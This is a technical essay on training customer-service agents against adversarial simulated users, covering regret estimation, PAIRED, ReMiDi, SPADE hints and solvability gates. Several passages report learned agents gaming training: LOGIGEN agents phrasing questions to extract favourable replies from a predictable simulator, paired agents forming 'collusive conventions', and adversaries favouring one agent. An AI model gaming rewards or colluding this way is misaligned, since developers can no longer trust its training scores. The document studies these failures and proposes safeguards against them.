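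A stronger antagonist would reduce this error but create another. If a frontier model serves as antagonist to a small learner, some of the gap will reflect ability that the small model cannot acquire, and the adversary will keep choosing users who require that ability. The theorem guaranteeing that the learner ends up at least as good as the antagonist assumes that the learner could copy it. A cautious choice would be to use several antagonists of about the learner's size, each trained differently, and set b to the highest of their average scores. This makes a shared blind spot less likely but requires more conversations.

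### Users that play favourites

PAIRED assumes that both agents face the same environment, but a user who can recognise them can break that assumption without breaking any of the loop's formal conditions. Suppose the antagonist writes in bullet points and the learner doesn't. A single user policy could then be "help anyone who writes in bullet points and hang up on everyone else". If the user can identify the agent from its first message, the largest gap it can create is

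max_u [ J(B, u) − J(A, u) ] = max_v J(B, v) − min_w J(A, w)

where v is how the user treats the antagonist and w is how it treats the learner. The last term is the minimax objective from which regret was supposed to escape. The adversary can again win by making the task impossible, as long as it does so only for the learner.

This user is technically solvable, since the learner could succeed by writing in bullet points. PAIRED's theorem also still holds, because the learner can match the antagonist by copying it. But the learner would learn only to use bullet points, and nothing about customer service. Dharna and colleagues describe robotics trials in which an adversary seemed to favour the antagonist, which suggests that the risk is real.

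Favouritism could also develop through familiarity. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a negotiation game in which each side has private values for books, hats and balls. Their larger agents agreed with their training partners in 97.4% of games, but with copies of themselves in only 71.3% on average. They attribute the difference to conventions that each pair had developed. Part of the difference may come from the difficulty of negotiating with a copy, since DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had no training partner, agreed with itself in only 75.3% of games. The trained agents also agreed with an unfamiliar model, GLM-5.2, in more than 92% of games, so a good deal of their skill transferred.

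A shared reward made the agent much less successful in a second task, in which a sales agent telephoned simulated customers and asked permission to stay in touch by WeChat. With separate rewards for agent and customer, the agent persuaded 89.6% of unfamiliar test customers at least once in three calls. When the two roles shared a reward in training, the figure fell to 38.0%, and Wang and colleagues report that the pair had developed "collusive conventions". In PAIRED, the adversary and the antagonist have a similar incentive to collude, because both gain when the antagonist succeeds.

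The antagonist may exploit the user without the adversary's help. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that learned to phrase their questions so that a predictable simulated user gave them extra hints or favourable replies. The agents' training rewards rose while their real competence fell. Making the user's replies more random reduced the problem. In a regret loop, an antagonist that learned to do this would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to the user's difficulty.

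#### Blinding and swapping

The simplest safeguard is to hide the agents' identities from the user model, which should receive only their messages, without names or any sign of which agent goes first. A separate model could also rewrite both agents' messages in one style. Rewriting hides habits such as bullet points and favourite greetings, but it can't hide which questions an agent asks.

Suppose a developer swaps roles by choosing at random which of the two agents counts as the antagonist, and hides the choice from the adversary. Favouring one agent then gives the adversary an average reward of zero, because it gains half the time and loses as much the other half. But a fair user who exposes a genuine weakness also averages zero, so the adversary has no reward signal to learn from. By contrast, the flexible regret of Gur and colleagues rewards a gap in either direction, so it also rewards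 favouritism towards either agent.

It would be more useful to swap the cues that identify the agents and keep the agents themselves in their roles. The rewriting model could put the learner's messages in the antagonist's style and vice versa, which gives four success rates. In this invented example, the raw gap between the agents is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50:

| | In the learner's style | In the antagonist's style |
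|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Antagonist | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Averaged over both styles, the antagonist scores 0.60 and the learner 0.50, so 0.10 of the gap comes from what the agents do and the other 0.40 from how they write. An adversary rewarded with 0.10 would have little reason to favour one style over the other.

For cues that rewriting can't remove, a developer has to rely on the disclosure rules, which require the user to answer a question whoever asks it. The developer could also test a third agent that had no part in the training. If it is about as capable as the antagonist but does as badly as the learner, favouritism is a likely explanation.

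### Users that never say what they want

Regret has a deeper problem with users who withhold information. Suppose a store has two keyboards in stock, one with a white backlight and one with no backlight. Yusuf will accept only one of them. He is equally likely to want either, and he never says which. An agent that knows his goal scores 1, but an honest agent has to guess, so it scores 0.5 on average however it chooses.

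Regret compares the learner with the best agent for each goal separately. For the Yusuf who wants no backlight, the best agent always picks the keyboard without one and scores 1. If the learner picks this keyboard with probability p, its regret is 1 − p with this Yusuf and p with the one who wants a white backlight. The larger of the two is 0.5 when the learner chooses at random, and no training can make it lower. With n equally likely items, the minimum is 1 − 1/n, so a customer who hides which of ten items they want guarantees a regret of at least 0.9.

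Regret therefore rewards the adversary for unfairness, and the reward grows with the number of options. The slow but fair customer in the earlier comparison also began with a regret of 0.50, but that fell to 0.05 as the learner improved. The silent Yusuf still produces a regret of 0.50, so the adversary will eventually prefer him.

A way to remove the error is to take the best agent's average over all the customers that look alike. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two versions of Yusuf, the regret becomes

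max_B ½[ J(B, θ₁) + J(B, θ₂) ] − ½[ J(A, θ₁) + J(A, θ₂) ] = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0

because no single agent can satisfy both. This matches the definition of solvability, but it requires the developer to know which customers look alike to the agent.

The two-agent loop gets close to this result by accident, because there is no gap on average when the antagonist also has to guess. This holds only while the antagonist doesn't know the hidden goal. It might memorise the answers to tasks that recur in training, or the user might develop a code, such as opening with "Hi" when he wants a white backlight and "Hello" when he doesn't. Giving the antagonist the hidden goal to make it stronger would restore the full gap of 0.5.

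#### How learning stagnates

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) calls the consequence regret stagnation. Its example mixes ordinary mazes with T-shaped ones in which the agent can't see which arm holds the goal. Reaching the goal in a T-maze earns 1 and missing it earns -1, so an agent that guesses averages 0 and has a regret of 1. Regret in an ordinary maze never exceeds 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones.

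In customer service, silent users with a regret of 0.5 would displace every fair user with lower regret, so a learner could remain 40 points below the best agent with a fair but disorganised customer and never meet that customer in training. The guarantee against goal misgeneralisation also weakens. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that when an agent can't see everything, their bound must allow for the lowest regret that any single policy can achieve. With the silent Yusuf among the users, that allowance is at least half the available return.

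One of Beukman and colleagues' experiments resembles the case of the silent customer. The agent chooses among 64 levers, one of which is correct, and the adversary decides whether the agent can see which. Rewards and penalties are ten times as large when the correct lever is hidden. An agent trained on the highest-regret levels guessed correctly about one time in 64 when the answer was hidden, the best possible rate. But it also failed when the answer was visible, because it had almost never trained on such levels.

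#### What the refinement repairs

Their remedy keeps the minimax-regret solution and adds further rounds:

1. Find a policy with the lowest worst-case regret, and record which levels the adversary used against it.
2. Freeze the policy's behaviour in every history that can arise on those levels. Remove the levels and play the game again over the rest, changing the policy only in other histories.
3. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

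Beukman and colleagues prove that each round leaves the agent's regret unchanged on the levels already removed and never raises its worst-case regret on those that remain. They call the resulting policy Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, and the practical version of their procedure ReMiDi. In the lever game, ReMiDi's agent was always right when it could see the answer, and it guessed as well as before when it couldn't. It also solved more test mazes than an agent given standard regret training, in the T-maze experiment and in another where the adversary could blindfold the agent.

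The researchers built these experiments to contain a trap, and they say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because practical estimates of regret are imperfect. The trap may be more common in conversation, because a user can easily withhold a fact.

ReMiDi would let a customer service agent return to fair users once it had finished with the silent ones, but it has two weaknesses in this setting. The first is that it freezes the behaviour the agent learned in the first round. Asking a silent Yusuf which keyboard he wants is no better than guessing at once, so the agent may have learned to guess. A fair Yusuf who would answer that question can open with exactly the same message. Because the response to that message is frozen, an agent that learned to guess will guess with him too and never discover that he would have answered. Beukman and colleagues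 acknowledge in general terms that the frozen behaviour can prevent the best result on later levels.

The other weakness is that ReMiDi has to determine whether a history could have arisen on an earlier level. An exact calculation was possible in the paper's environments, but two conversations with a language model rarely match word for word, so an exact comparison would treat a silent user as new whenever the wording changed. A workable version would need to compare which facts the user has revealed. A developer who can do that could also require the user to reveal every fact the agent needs, as checks of information coverage do, which would keep silent users out of the loop.

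### Keeping three learners stable

Even with a sound reward, the loop trains three models at once, and each one's task changes as the others learn. Mediratta and colleagues examined why PAIRED tends to perform worse than its theory predicts. The maze adversary sets more than 169 parameters before it receives a single number as its reward. An adversary that writes instructions for a user would face a similar problem, and conversation would add noise.

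They found two main failures. In the mazes, the adversary stopped exploring and settled on a narrow range of designs, with fewer and fewer walls. In a car-racing simulator, the learner fell behind the antagonist early and never caught up. The adversary could then earn its reward from very simple tracks, on which the antagonist did well and the learner still failed. After 5 million training steps, the learner couldn't drive a plain round track that the antagonist handled easily, although both used the same training algorithm and had seen the same tracks.

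PAIRED improved most on the test mazes when an exploration bonus was combined with having the learner imitate the antagonist. This combination reached a 59% success rate, while the bonus alone raised the rate to 45% and imitation alone lowered it to 18%. In car racing, the best results came from combining the bonus with mutual imitation, in which each agent copies the other. Mutual imitation did less well in the mazes, so the best combination seems to depend on the task.

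Wang and colleagues saw a similar collapse in conversation with only two models learning. Their sales agent's reward began to decay after about 25 training iterations, and its speech became repetitive. They stopped the run at iteration 39 of a planned 90. They prevented the collapse by training one side against an earlier version of the other about 30% of the time, and by making the customer learn more slowly than the agent, with half as many updates and a tenth of the learning rate. They tested these changes only together, so either one alone might have been enough.

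Adding more users is not a reliable substitute. When Wang and colleagues trained the sales agent against three fixed frontier models, it persuaded 64.2% of test customers, fewer than when it trained against any single fixed customer model. Yu and colleagues had better results with simulators that kept learning. Training with these raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 14% over training with one fixed simulator.

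A two-agent loop could borrow most of these measures. Using earlier versions of the antagonist would make it harder for the user to recognise the current one, and an exploration bonus would discourage the adversary from relying on a single trick. Imitation would help most with users the learner always fails with, since GRPO gives it nothing to learn from in those cases. But the learner would copy whatever made the antagonist succeed, including a greeting that wins the user's favour, so a developer would need to check for favouritism before training the learner on the antagonist's conversations.

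## Estimating regret with a single agent

Training a second agent takes more time, and that agent often fails in the same places as the learner. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) trained maze agents with several methods on the same type of processor. PAIRED, which uses a second agent, took about 23.5 hours, while prioritised level replay, which does not, took just under seven.

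They also added a key and a locked door to the mazes, and found that learners trained with PAIRED did extremely badly on test mazes that required fetching the key. They attribute this to a blind spot that the antagonist probably shared with the learner, since both had trained on the same mazes.

Single-agent methods try to estimate regret from the learner alone. The older ones use the learner's errors in predicting its own return, while a newer one compares the learner's results with and without a hint.

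### Errors in the agent's own predictions

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms train a value function, V(s), alongside the agent to predict the agent's return from state s onwards. Two common estimates of regret compare these predictions with what happened, using rollouts that the agent needs for training anyway. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which the agent did better than predicted, counting every shortfall as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the predicted return from the best return the agent has achieved on the task.

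Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and V predicts the learner's success rate, p, throughout the conversation. A success exceeds the prediction by 1 − p and happens with probability p, so the positive value loss is p(1 − p), which is also the formula for learnability. Maximum Monte Carlo gives 1 − p once the learner has succeeded, and 0 before that. An impossible user therefore scores 0 on both measures. But if Yusuf Rossi never says which of two keyboards he wants, the learner succeeds half the time by guessing, and the positive value loss is 0.25, the maximum of p(1 − p).

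Mead and colleagues object that both estimates miss the hardest tasks. Positive value loss measures unexpected success, but an agent is more likely to fail unexpectedly on a hard task. Maximum Monte Carlo requires the agent to succeed at least once, which is rare on a hard task. In practice, both tend to favour tasks that the agent already solves. On the test mazes that required a key, agents trained by level replay succeeded in 3% of attempts with positive value loss and 29% with maximum Monte Carlo, compared with 52% for agents trained on random mazes.

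Their alternative, maximised negative advantage, is high for attempts that went wrong after a promising start. It is the highest return the value function predicted at any point in an attempt, minus an estimate of the return the agent went on to get. If V predicts a 90% chance of success once Yusuf has named both items, and the agent then exchanges the keyboard too soon, the score is high. With this regret estimate, level replay solved 84% of attempts on the same mazes.

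V may also predict success with an impossible user at first, because a customer who will never say yes may behave like any other until the agent asks for confirmation. Mead and colleagues saw that such overestimates could give unsolvable mazes high scores, so they set the score to zero for any maze the agent has never solved. This also excludes tasks that are solvable but still too hard for the agent. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which most randomly generated levels are impossible, the new estimate lost its advantage over maximum Monte Carlo. Both reached 36% under plain replay, but when the method also edited stored levels, the new estimate reached 21% and maximum Monte Carlo reached 51%.

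In *TRACED*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) also object that positive value loss captures only part of the regret at a single step. It covers the error in the value estimate, but leaves out the reward lost immediately by choosing the wrong action and the loss of future value. They therefore train a second model to predict what the agent will observe next, and add its average error to the score. TRACED also favours tasks that seem to help with other tasks. With both changes, it raised the mean success rate on test mazes by 22% relative to the strongest earlier method after the same number of updates, while using 6% more computing time.

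In a conversation, the next observation is usually the user's reply, so the added term would reward users whose replies are hard to predict. A customer who contradicts himself at random would keep scoring well no matter how long the agent trained. GRPO also has no value function, so a developer would have to add one to use value-error estimates.

### Regret from a hint

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, replace the antagonist with the learner itself, helped by a hint. SPADE (Self-Play in Adaptive Synthetic Executable Environments) uses one language model in two roles. As the designer, it writes training environments. As the agent, it tries to solve them. A round of training works as follows:

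1. The designer reads a document from a large text collection, along with records of earlier environments, and writes a new environment as a Python program. The program keeps a hidden state, updates it after each action and gives the reward.
2. In a separate call, the designer reads the program's source code and writes a hint of a few sentences. Its instructions ask for the key insight or strategy and the format of the answer, but forbid the exact answer.
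3. The agent plays the environment without the hint and, in separate attempts, with it. It never sees the source code.
4. The designer earns a reward based on the difference between the two average returns. The agent earns a reward for its own success without the hint.
5. GRPO updates the model's weights, which both roles share.

If r̄(e) is the agent's average return in environment e and r̄(e | h) is its average with hint h, the estimated regret is

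regret ≈ r̄(e | h) − r̄(e)

A large difference means the agent can solve the environment with help but not reliably alone, and these are the environments where it has most to learn. A small difference means the agent has mastered the environment if both returns are high, but if both are low, Liu and colleagues treat the environment as intractable. In one of their examples, a hint that almost gave away which measurements to take raised the average return from 0 to 1. In another, a hint that narrowed the range of settings to search raised the return from 0.30 to 0.65.

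This arrangement avoids some of PAIRED's problems. It doesn't require training a second model, which could fall behind, and the hinted agent has the same weights as the unhinted one, so its success can't come from greater ability. It can also solve tasks that an antagonist with the same training would fail, such as a maze with a key, if the hint includes what the key is for. But the regret estimate now depends on the quality of the hint.

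### What the equilibrium result assumes

Like PAIRED, SPADE has an equilibrium theorem. The designer chooses a probability distribution over a finite set of environments, and its payoff is the expected hint-based regret. The agent chooses a policy, and its payoff is its expected return without hints. Liu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- The designer produces only valid environments, whose rules are consistent and whose solutions a program can check.
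- With the hint, any policy earns exactly the best return that any available policy could earn in that environment without it.
- Some single policy can match the hinted results in every environment without hints.

Under these assumptions, the regret at any pure Nash equilibrium is zero in every valid environment, and the agent performs as well without hints as any available policy could. The proof has two steps. If the regret were positive in environments the designer uses, the agent could do better by switching to the policy in the third assumption. If it were positive in any other environment, the designer could do better by using only that environment.

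The best available return is 1 with either version of the silent Yusuf, and an agent can achieve it when given a hint that names the right keyboard, so the second assumption holds. But no single policy can score 1 with both versions, so the third assumption fails and the theorem doesn't apply to this pair.

The second assumption is also demanding, because a real hint can be vague or misleading. The theorem treats the hint for each environment as fixed, but in training the designer writes it. Liu and colleagues say that their theory doesn't prove that hint-based regret produces the best curriculum.

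### The reward used in training

The designer's actual reward gives more weight to the agent's success rate than to regret. If g is the difference made by the hint and w is the agent's success rate without it, the reward is

0.4 × min(1, max(0, g) / 0.15) + 0.6 × b(w)

The function b(w) equals 1 when the success rate is between 0.4 and 0.6, and falls linearly to 0 over the next 0.25 on either side. Liu and colleagues intend this part to control difficulty, and the regret part to pick out the most teachable environments within the band. In the regret part, any difference of 0.15 or more receives the full 0.4, and a negative difference counts as zero.

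The table shows the formula's results for simulated customers. The first three have the same success rates as in the earlier comparison of users, but the hinted learner replaces the antagonist.

| User | Without hint | With hint | From regret | From success rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperative | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Slow to disclose, but solvable | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
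| Solvable, but the learner always fails unaided | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Never says which keyboard, and the hint doesn't either | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Never says which keyboard, but the hint does | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The formula gives zero for a user whom the agent can never satisfy. But it gives the maximum for a silent Yusuf whose hint names the keyboard, and even if the hint is uninformative, it gives him a higher score than a solvable customer with whom the learner always fails. A customer who leaves the agent to choose between two options produces a success rate in the middle of the target band, and training cannot change that rate.

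The floor at zero adds a smaller distortion. With 16 attempts in each condition and a true success rate of 0.5 in both, the hinted attempts will often succeed more by chance. Because the floor raises negative differences to zero, a useless hint earns about a third of the maximum regret reward on average. This error is largest for tasks that the agent solves about half the time, which the other part of the reward already favours.

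### What training with SPADE achieved

In the main experiment, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters designed and played text-based games. Its average score on eight outside tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning rose from 50.2 to 58.3, a gain of 8.1 points. The largest gain from training on a fixed set of environments was 2.8 points.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the designer's reward with a signal of learning progress, which measures how far the agent's success in an environment is from its recent average on the same skill, in either direction. This led to a gain of 5.7 points. One weakness is that an environment the agent always solves can score as highly as one it never solves.

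The comparison favours SPADE's whole reward over the progress signal alone, but doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from regret. SPADE combined regret with the target band for success rates and gave the band more weight. None of the reported variants rewarded the designer for the band alone.

Results from smaller models suggest that the band may account for much of the improvement. Only the 30-billion-parameter model had a positive estimate of regret throughout training. For the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, the estimate stayed below zero for long stretches, meaning the agents did worse with the hints than without them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to misleading hints and noise. The floor turned these negative values into zeros, so for much of the time the designer's reward depended mainly on the success rate. The two models still gained 5.2 and 5.7 points.

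The designer got better at matching environments to the agent. Liu and colleagues count an environment as learnable if the agent succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time. In the main experiment, the learnable share was 16% both in the first 40 steps and around the middle of training, and it reached 31% near the end. The remaining environments include those the agent had mastered as well as those it couldn't solve, so the figures don't show how many were impossible. A language model judged 97–98% of the environments well-posed throughout training.

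#### Tool use without difficult users

In a second version, SPADE designs tool-use tasks that resemble customer service. Each environment has simulated tools, a database and a user with three to five instructions. The program gives the first instruction, checks the database after each tool call, and releases the next instruction once the current one is complete. The hint is a step-by-step plan, such as looking up a record, updating it and then checking the result, but the agent has to find the exact details through the tools.

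These users never resist, answer questions or change their behaviour in response to the agent. They can leave out information, such as the order number when asking to cancel their most recent order, but the agent can look it up with a tool. In another variant, one instruction is irrelevant and the agent has to decline it. The tasks are difficult because of the tools and the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether hint-based regret would keep an adversarial customer fair.

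Other safeguards besides regret also keep these tasks solvable. The designer's instructions require every value the checker expects to be available to the agent, either from the user's words or from a tool. In one example of a broken task, the user asks for a visit "next week", but the checker requires a date on or after one the agent never learns. A separate language model then screens out impossible tasks, and simpler checks confirm that the program runs.

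Training a 30-billion-parameter model on these tasks raised its scores by 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, and by 5.7 on a test of function calling over several turns. Its score rose by 3.6 points on τ²-bench, where the agent has to serve a simulated customer in conversation.

### Hints from other models

In SPADE, the same model writes a hint and uses it. In *Environment Duels*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models use each other's hints. Nine frontier models each wrote ten environments, with a hint for each. Every model then played all 90 environments, including its own, with and without the hint, on four random seeds and with a limit of 24 actions. The environments were text games about tasks such as planning deliveries or finding the fault in a cooling system, with no simulated customer.

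Hint lift, the success rate with the hint minus the success rate without it, corresponds to regret. After the first round, each author saw anonymous results and three pairs of attempts by other models, each pair containing one attempt with the hint and one without. The author could then revise the environment and the hint once, and all the models played again.

| | Before revision | After revision |
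|---|---|---|
| Success without the hint | 84.9% | 78.5% |
| Success with the hint | 91.2% | 91.9% |
| Hint lift, in points | 6.3 | 13.4 |

Unaided success fell while hinted success hardly changed, so the hints could resolve most of the added difficulty. Making the tasks impossible would have lowered both rates. The authors achieved this after seeing only a few example attempts, and without any training.

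#### Hints that break correct attempts

The lift is the share of attempts that failed without the hint and succeeded with it, minus the share that did the opposite. A hint can have zero lift either because it changes nothing or because it breaks as many attempts as it fixes. After revision, hints fixed 79% of the failures but broke about 5% of the successes.

Most of the breaks came from a mismatch between the model that wrote the hint and the model that played. Hints from the strongest group of models turned 17.7% of the weakest group's correct attempts into failures, while no group's hints did this to more than 3.1% of the strongest group's. Strong models tended to describe how the task worked and leave the player to deduce what to do, while weaker ones named the trap and the right move. Weak players that failed with a strong model's hint typically did so after 13 actions. Without the hint,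 they had succeeded by exploring slowly for about 20.

A low or negative lift is thus weak evidence that no agent could serve a simulated customer. A hint that the shop's policy allows one exchange call per order might help a strong agent collect all the items first, but a weaker agent might conclude that it can exchange only one item. Because a hint has to suit the agent, a developer who sees no lift should try a plainer hint before discarding the customer.

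Jin and colleagues also tested whether lift predicts how much a model can learn. They had four authors write 200 new environments each, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3.8-27B on each author's set, without hints. Before training, the model's lift on the authors' original environments had been 17.5, 10, 10 and 5 points. In the same order, the trained copies gained an average of 2.0, 1.3, 1.1 and 0.1 points on five outside benchmarks. It is encouraging that higher lift went with larger gains, but four authors are too few to establish a reliable relationship.

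#### The tasks that nobody solved unaided

Each combination of environment and seed gave one task instance, for a total of 360. Jin and colleagues audited every instance that all nine models had failed without the hint, or that all nine had failed with it. There were only three, and no model had solved any of them without the hint. With the hint, eight models solved one of them, and four models solved each of the other two.

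These three instances would look like excellent training tasks on SPADE's measure, with lifts of 0.89, 0.44 and 0.44. Two strong models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, inspected the source code and found a winning sequence of actions for each instance, but both judged all three invalid, as did a human reviewer. One task required the player to plan deliveries but hid the deadlines until after delivery. The other two came from a single environment whose stated temperature rule didn't match the code.

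Each author had already reviewed their own environment, and the instructions forbade secrets that a player couldn't discover. The audit covered only instances with at least one condition in which every model failed. It would have missed an invalid task that one model solved by luck, so the count of three is a minimum.

### What a hint may reveal

The problem with hidden deadlines also arises in conversation when the hint reveals something the user would never say. An unsolvable conversation then looks solvable, and the developer rewards the adversary for a user from whom the learner can learn nothing, because the learner will never have the hint when it serves a customer. If Yusuf is silent, a hint that names his keyboard has the same effect as telling an antagonist the hidden goal.

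SPADE's procedure would make this mistake easy, because its hint writer reads the source code. In customer service, the equivalent hint writer could read the hidden goal and the validator. Forbidding hints from stating the exact answer helps only a little, because a hint like "he dislikes lights on his keyboard" gives away as much as an item number.

A safer hint tells the agent how to find out what it needs. Suppose a learner handles Yusuf's exchange correctly except that, when the RGB keyboard is out of stock, it picks one of the two alternatives without asking. The expected success rates are then:

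| | No hint | Hint to ask for his second choice | Hint that names the keyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yusuf answers when asked | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yusuf never says | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The hint that names the keyboard produces a gap of 0.50 with both the fair and the unfair Yusuf, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The hint to ask produces the same gap with the fair Yusuf but none with the unfair one, who doesn't answer. A good hint therefore helps only if the user supplies the missing fact, so its success is evidence that he does.

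The general rule is that a hint may contain advice on strategy and any fact that the agent could have learned in time from the user, the tools or the shop's policy. "In time" means before an action that the agent can't undo, a condition that Jin and colleagues also set for the rules of their games. In the exchange case, this gives the following:

| Hint | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collect every item before making the exchange | Yes | The policy requires it |
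| If he won't give his email, ask for his name and postcode | Yes | The policy accepts either |
| The RGB keyboard is out of stock | Yes | A tool shows this |
| Ask what he would accept instead | Yes | It works only if he answers |
| He wants the keyboard with no backlight | No | It assumes that he would say so |
| The item number that the validator expects | No | It gives away the answer |
| Make the exchange without waiting for a yes | No | It breaks the policy, though the validator would accept the result |
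| Open with "Good morning", or he won't cooperate | No | It is a password that no agent could guess |

The ban on naming the keyboard in the hint is stricter than the general rule requires. If the disclosure rules oblige Yusuf to give his second choice when asked, the agent could have learned it by asking, so naming it wouldn't make an unsolvable task look solvable. But a developer would then have to confirm separately that Yusuf follows those rules, whereas a hint to ask him tests this directly.

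The last two hints in the table show why checking for secret facts isn't enough. If a customer never confirms, a hint to proceed anyway would raise the success rate from 0 to 1, so a developer needs to check the hinted conversations for policy breaches as well as the right final state. The password hint is a version of the favouritism that can arise with two agents. If one model writes both the user's behaviour and the hint, it can create a gap by having the user respond to a phrase found only in the hint. Jin and colleagues told authors not to let an environment detect the hint or reward a player for mentioning it, and the same should apply to simulated users.

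A developer can enforce part of this without judging each hint. The developer can withhold the hidden goal and the validator from the hint writer, and show it only the policy, the tools and the kinds of question the user must answer. The developer can also use the same hint for several versions of the task. If Yusuf wants no backlight in half the versions and a white one in the other half, a hint that is true in all of them can't state his choice. Jin and colleagues similarly require hints to be accurate on every seed.

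Sharing a hint won't expose a secret that stays the same in every version, such as a rule in the shop's software that contradicts its written policy. To catch such a secret, the developer has to check that the agent could have read or asked for each fact in the hint.

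## Testing solvability with a reference agent

Another way to check a simulated user is to have a second agent, called the reference agent, try to serve it. The developer runs the reference agent against the proposed user k times and admits the user if the validator accepts at least m of the rollouts.

Inspecting a task is rarely enough to tell whether it can be solved. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025) paired random instructions with random mazes, and most of the pairs were unsolvable. Restricting each instruction to objects in its maze makes a solvable pair more likely, but the key to a door can still be somewhere the agent can't reach. They note that guaranteeing solvability may require solving the problem while generating it.

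*Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg et al., 2026) used a reference agent to select training tasks for agents that work at the command line. A language model wrote each task, private notes on the exact files and values expected, and a test based on those notes. OpenAI's o3 attempted each task 16 times without seeing the notes, and the researchers kept the task if o3 succeeded at least once (k = 16, m = 1). This removed about half of the candidate tasks. Training on the remaining 3,255 raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success on similar new tasks from 10.7% to 53.3%, although this doesn't show how much the filtering contributed.

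### A gate does not rank users

The gate only accepts or rejects a user, so an admitted user may be easy or hard. In *Endless Terminals*, o3 solved about half of the admitted tasks on every one of its 16 attempts. Regret also ranks users, so an adversary can use it as its whole reward. With a gate, the adversary needs a second reward for the users that pass.

Rewarding the adversary by the learner's failure rate favours users who barely pass. Suppose the learner never satisfies a certain user and the reference satisfies them 5% of the time. The table compares this user with the slow but solvable customer from earlier, with m set to 1. The last three columns give the adversary's expected reward, which is the chance of admission times the learner's failure rate.

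| User | Learner | Reference | Regret | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow to disclose | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Nearly impossible | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

With regret as its reward, the adversary always does best by proposing the slow customer. With the gate, it does best by proposing the slow customer at 4 or 16 attempts, but the nearly impossible one at 64. Extra attempts make the gate less likely to reject a hard user, but they also increase the adversary's expected reward for proposing users whom almost no agent can satisfy.

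### What failed attempts can prove

If the reference satisfies a user with probability p and the rollouts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. With m = 1, the user therefore passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ:

| Reference's success rate | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.20 | 59% | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 56% | 96% |
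| 0.01 | 4% | 15% | 47% |

A gate with four attempts rejects 41% of the users whom the reference satisfies one time in five.

When every attempt fails, the developer can still put an upper limit on p. The 95% upper bound is the value at which k failures in a row would have had a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)ᵏ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

which is about 45% for five attempts and 17% for 16. Five failures are thus compatible with a reference that succeeds almost half the time.

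The probability that a rejected user is impossible also depends on which users the adversary proposes. Suppose a quarter of its users are impossible and the reference satisfies each of the others 20% of the time. If the reference fails to satisfy a user in 16 attempts, the probability that the user is impossible is 92%. If the reference satisfies the others only 5% of the time, that probability drops to 43%.

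Even a very low p describes only this reference agent, and a better one might succeed. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent failed all eight runs on 83 of 128 tasks. Modified versions of the agent solved seven of those 83 tasks at least once, succeeding in 10 of 664 further runs. The paper doesn't attribute these successes to the modifications, because more runs of the original agent would be expected to produce a few too. The other 76 tasks remained unsolved, and it's unclear from the counts alone whether they were broken or too hard.

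*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) made up to 256 attempts per task with GPT-5 on 555 machine-learning research tasks that had passed automatic checks. GPT-5 never produced a valid solution for 13.0% of the tasks, and for another 22.2% its valid solutions never beat the baseline. The paper kept these tasks as examples beyond GPT-5's ability. Requiring GPT-5 to beat the baseline at least once would have discarded 35% of the tasks, including any that were hard but sound.

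### Choosing the reference

A stronger reference agent makes fewer false rejections. *X-Coder* (2026) tested several models on its generated programming problems, with one attempt per problem. GPT-5-High passed fewer than 20% of the test cases on 3.07% of the problems, while the older R1-0528 did so on 13.12%. The paper treats failures by GPT-5-High as a practical sign that a problem may be ambiguous, unsolvable or wrongly tested. A developer who applied the same rule with R1-0528 would flag about four times as many problems. But a strong reference also admits simulated users who are far too hard for the learner, and GRPO gives the learner no signal from them while every rollout fails.

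An earlier checkpoint of the learner takes less compute to run and has abilities similar to the current learner's. If the checkpoint satisfies a user and the current learner doesn't, training has probably damaged a skill, and the user is worth practising with. But an early checkpoint works poorly as the main filter, because it would reject most users who require something the learner has only recently learned.

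The developer can test with a group of models and admit a user if any of them succeeds. This reduces false rejections only if the models fail with different users. *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026) used a group differently, rewarding a model for writing mathematics questions on which three solvers disagreed. Two of the solvers were the same Qwen model at different levels of randomness, and the third was a Llama model. Scores on competition mathematics rose by 1.34 points with about three times the computation, but the new method also had an extra round of question-writer training, which may explain part of the gain. Disagreement is also weak evidence of solvability, since three agents will disagree if they have to guess which keyboard a silent Yusuf Rossi wants.

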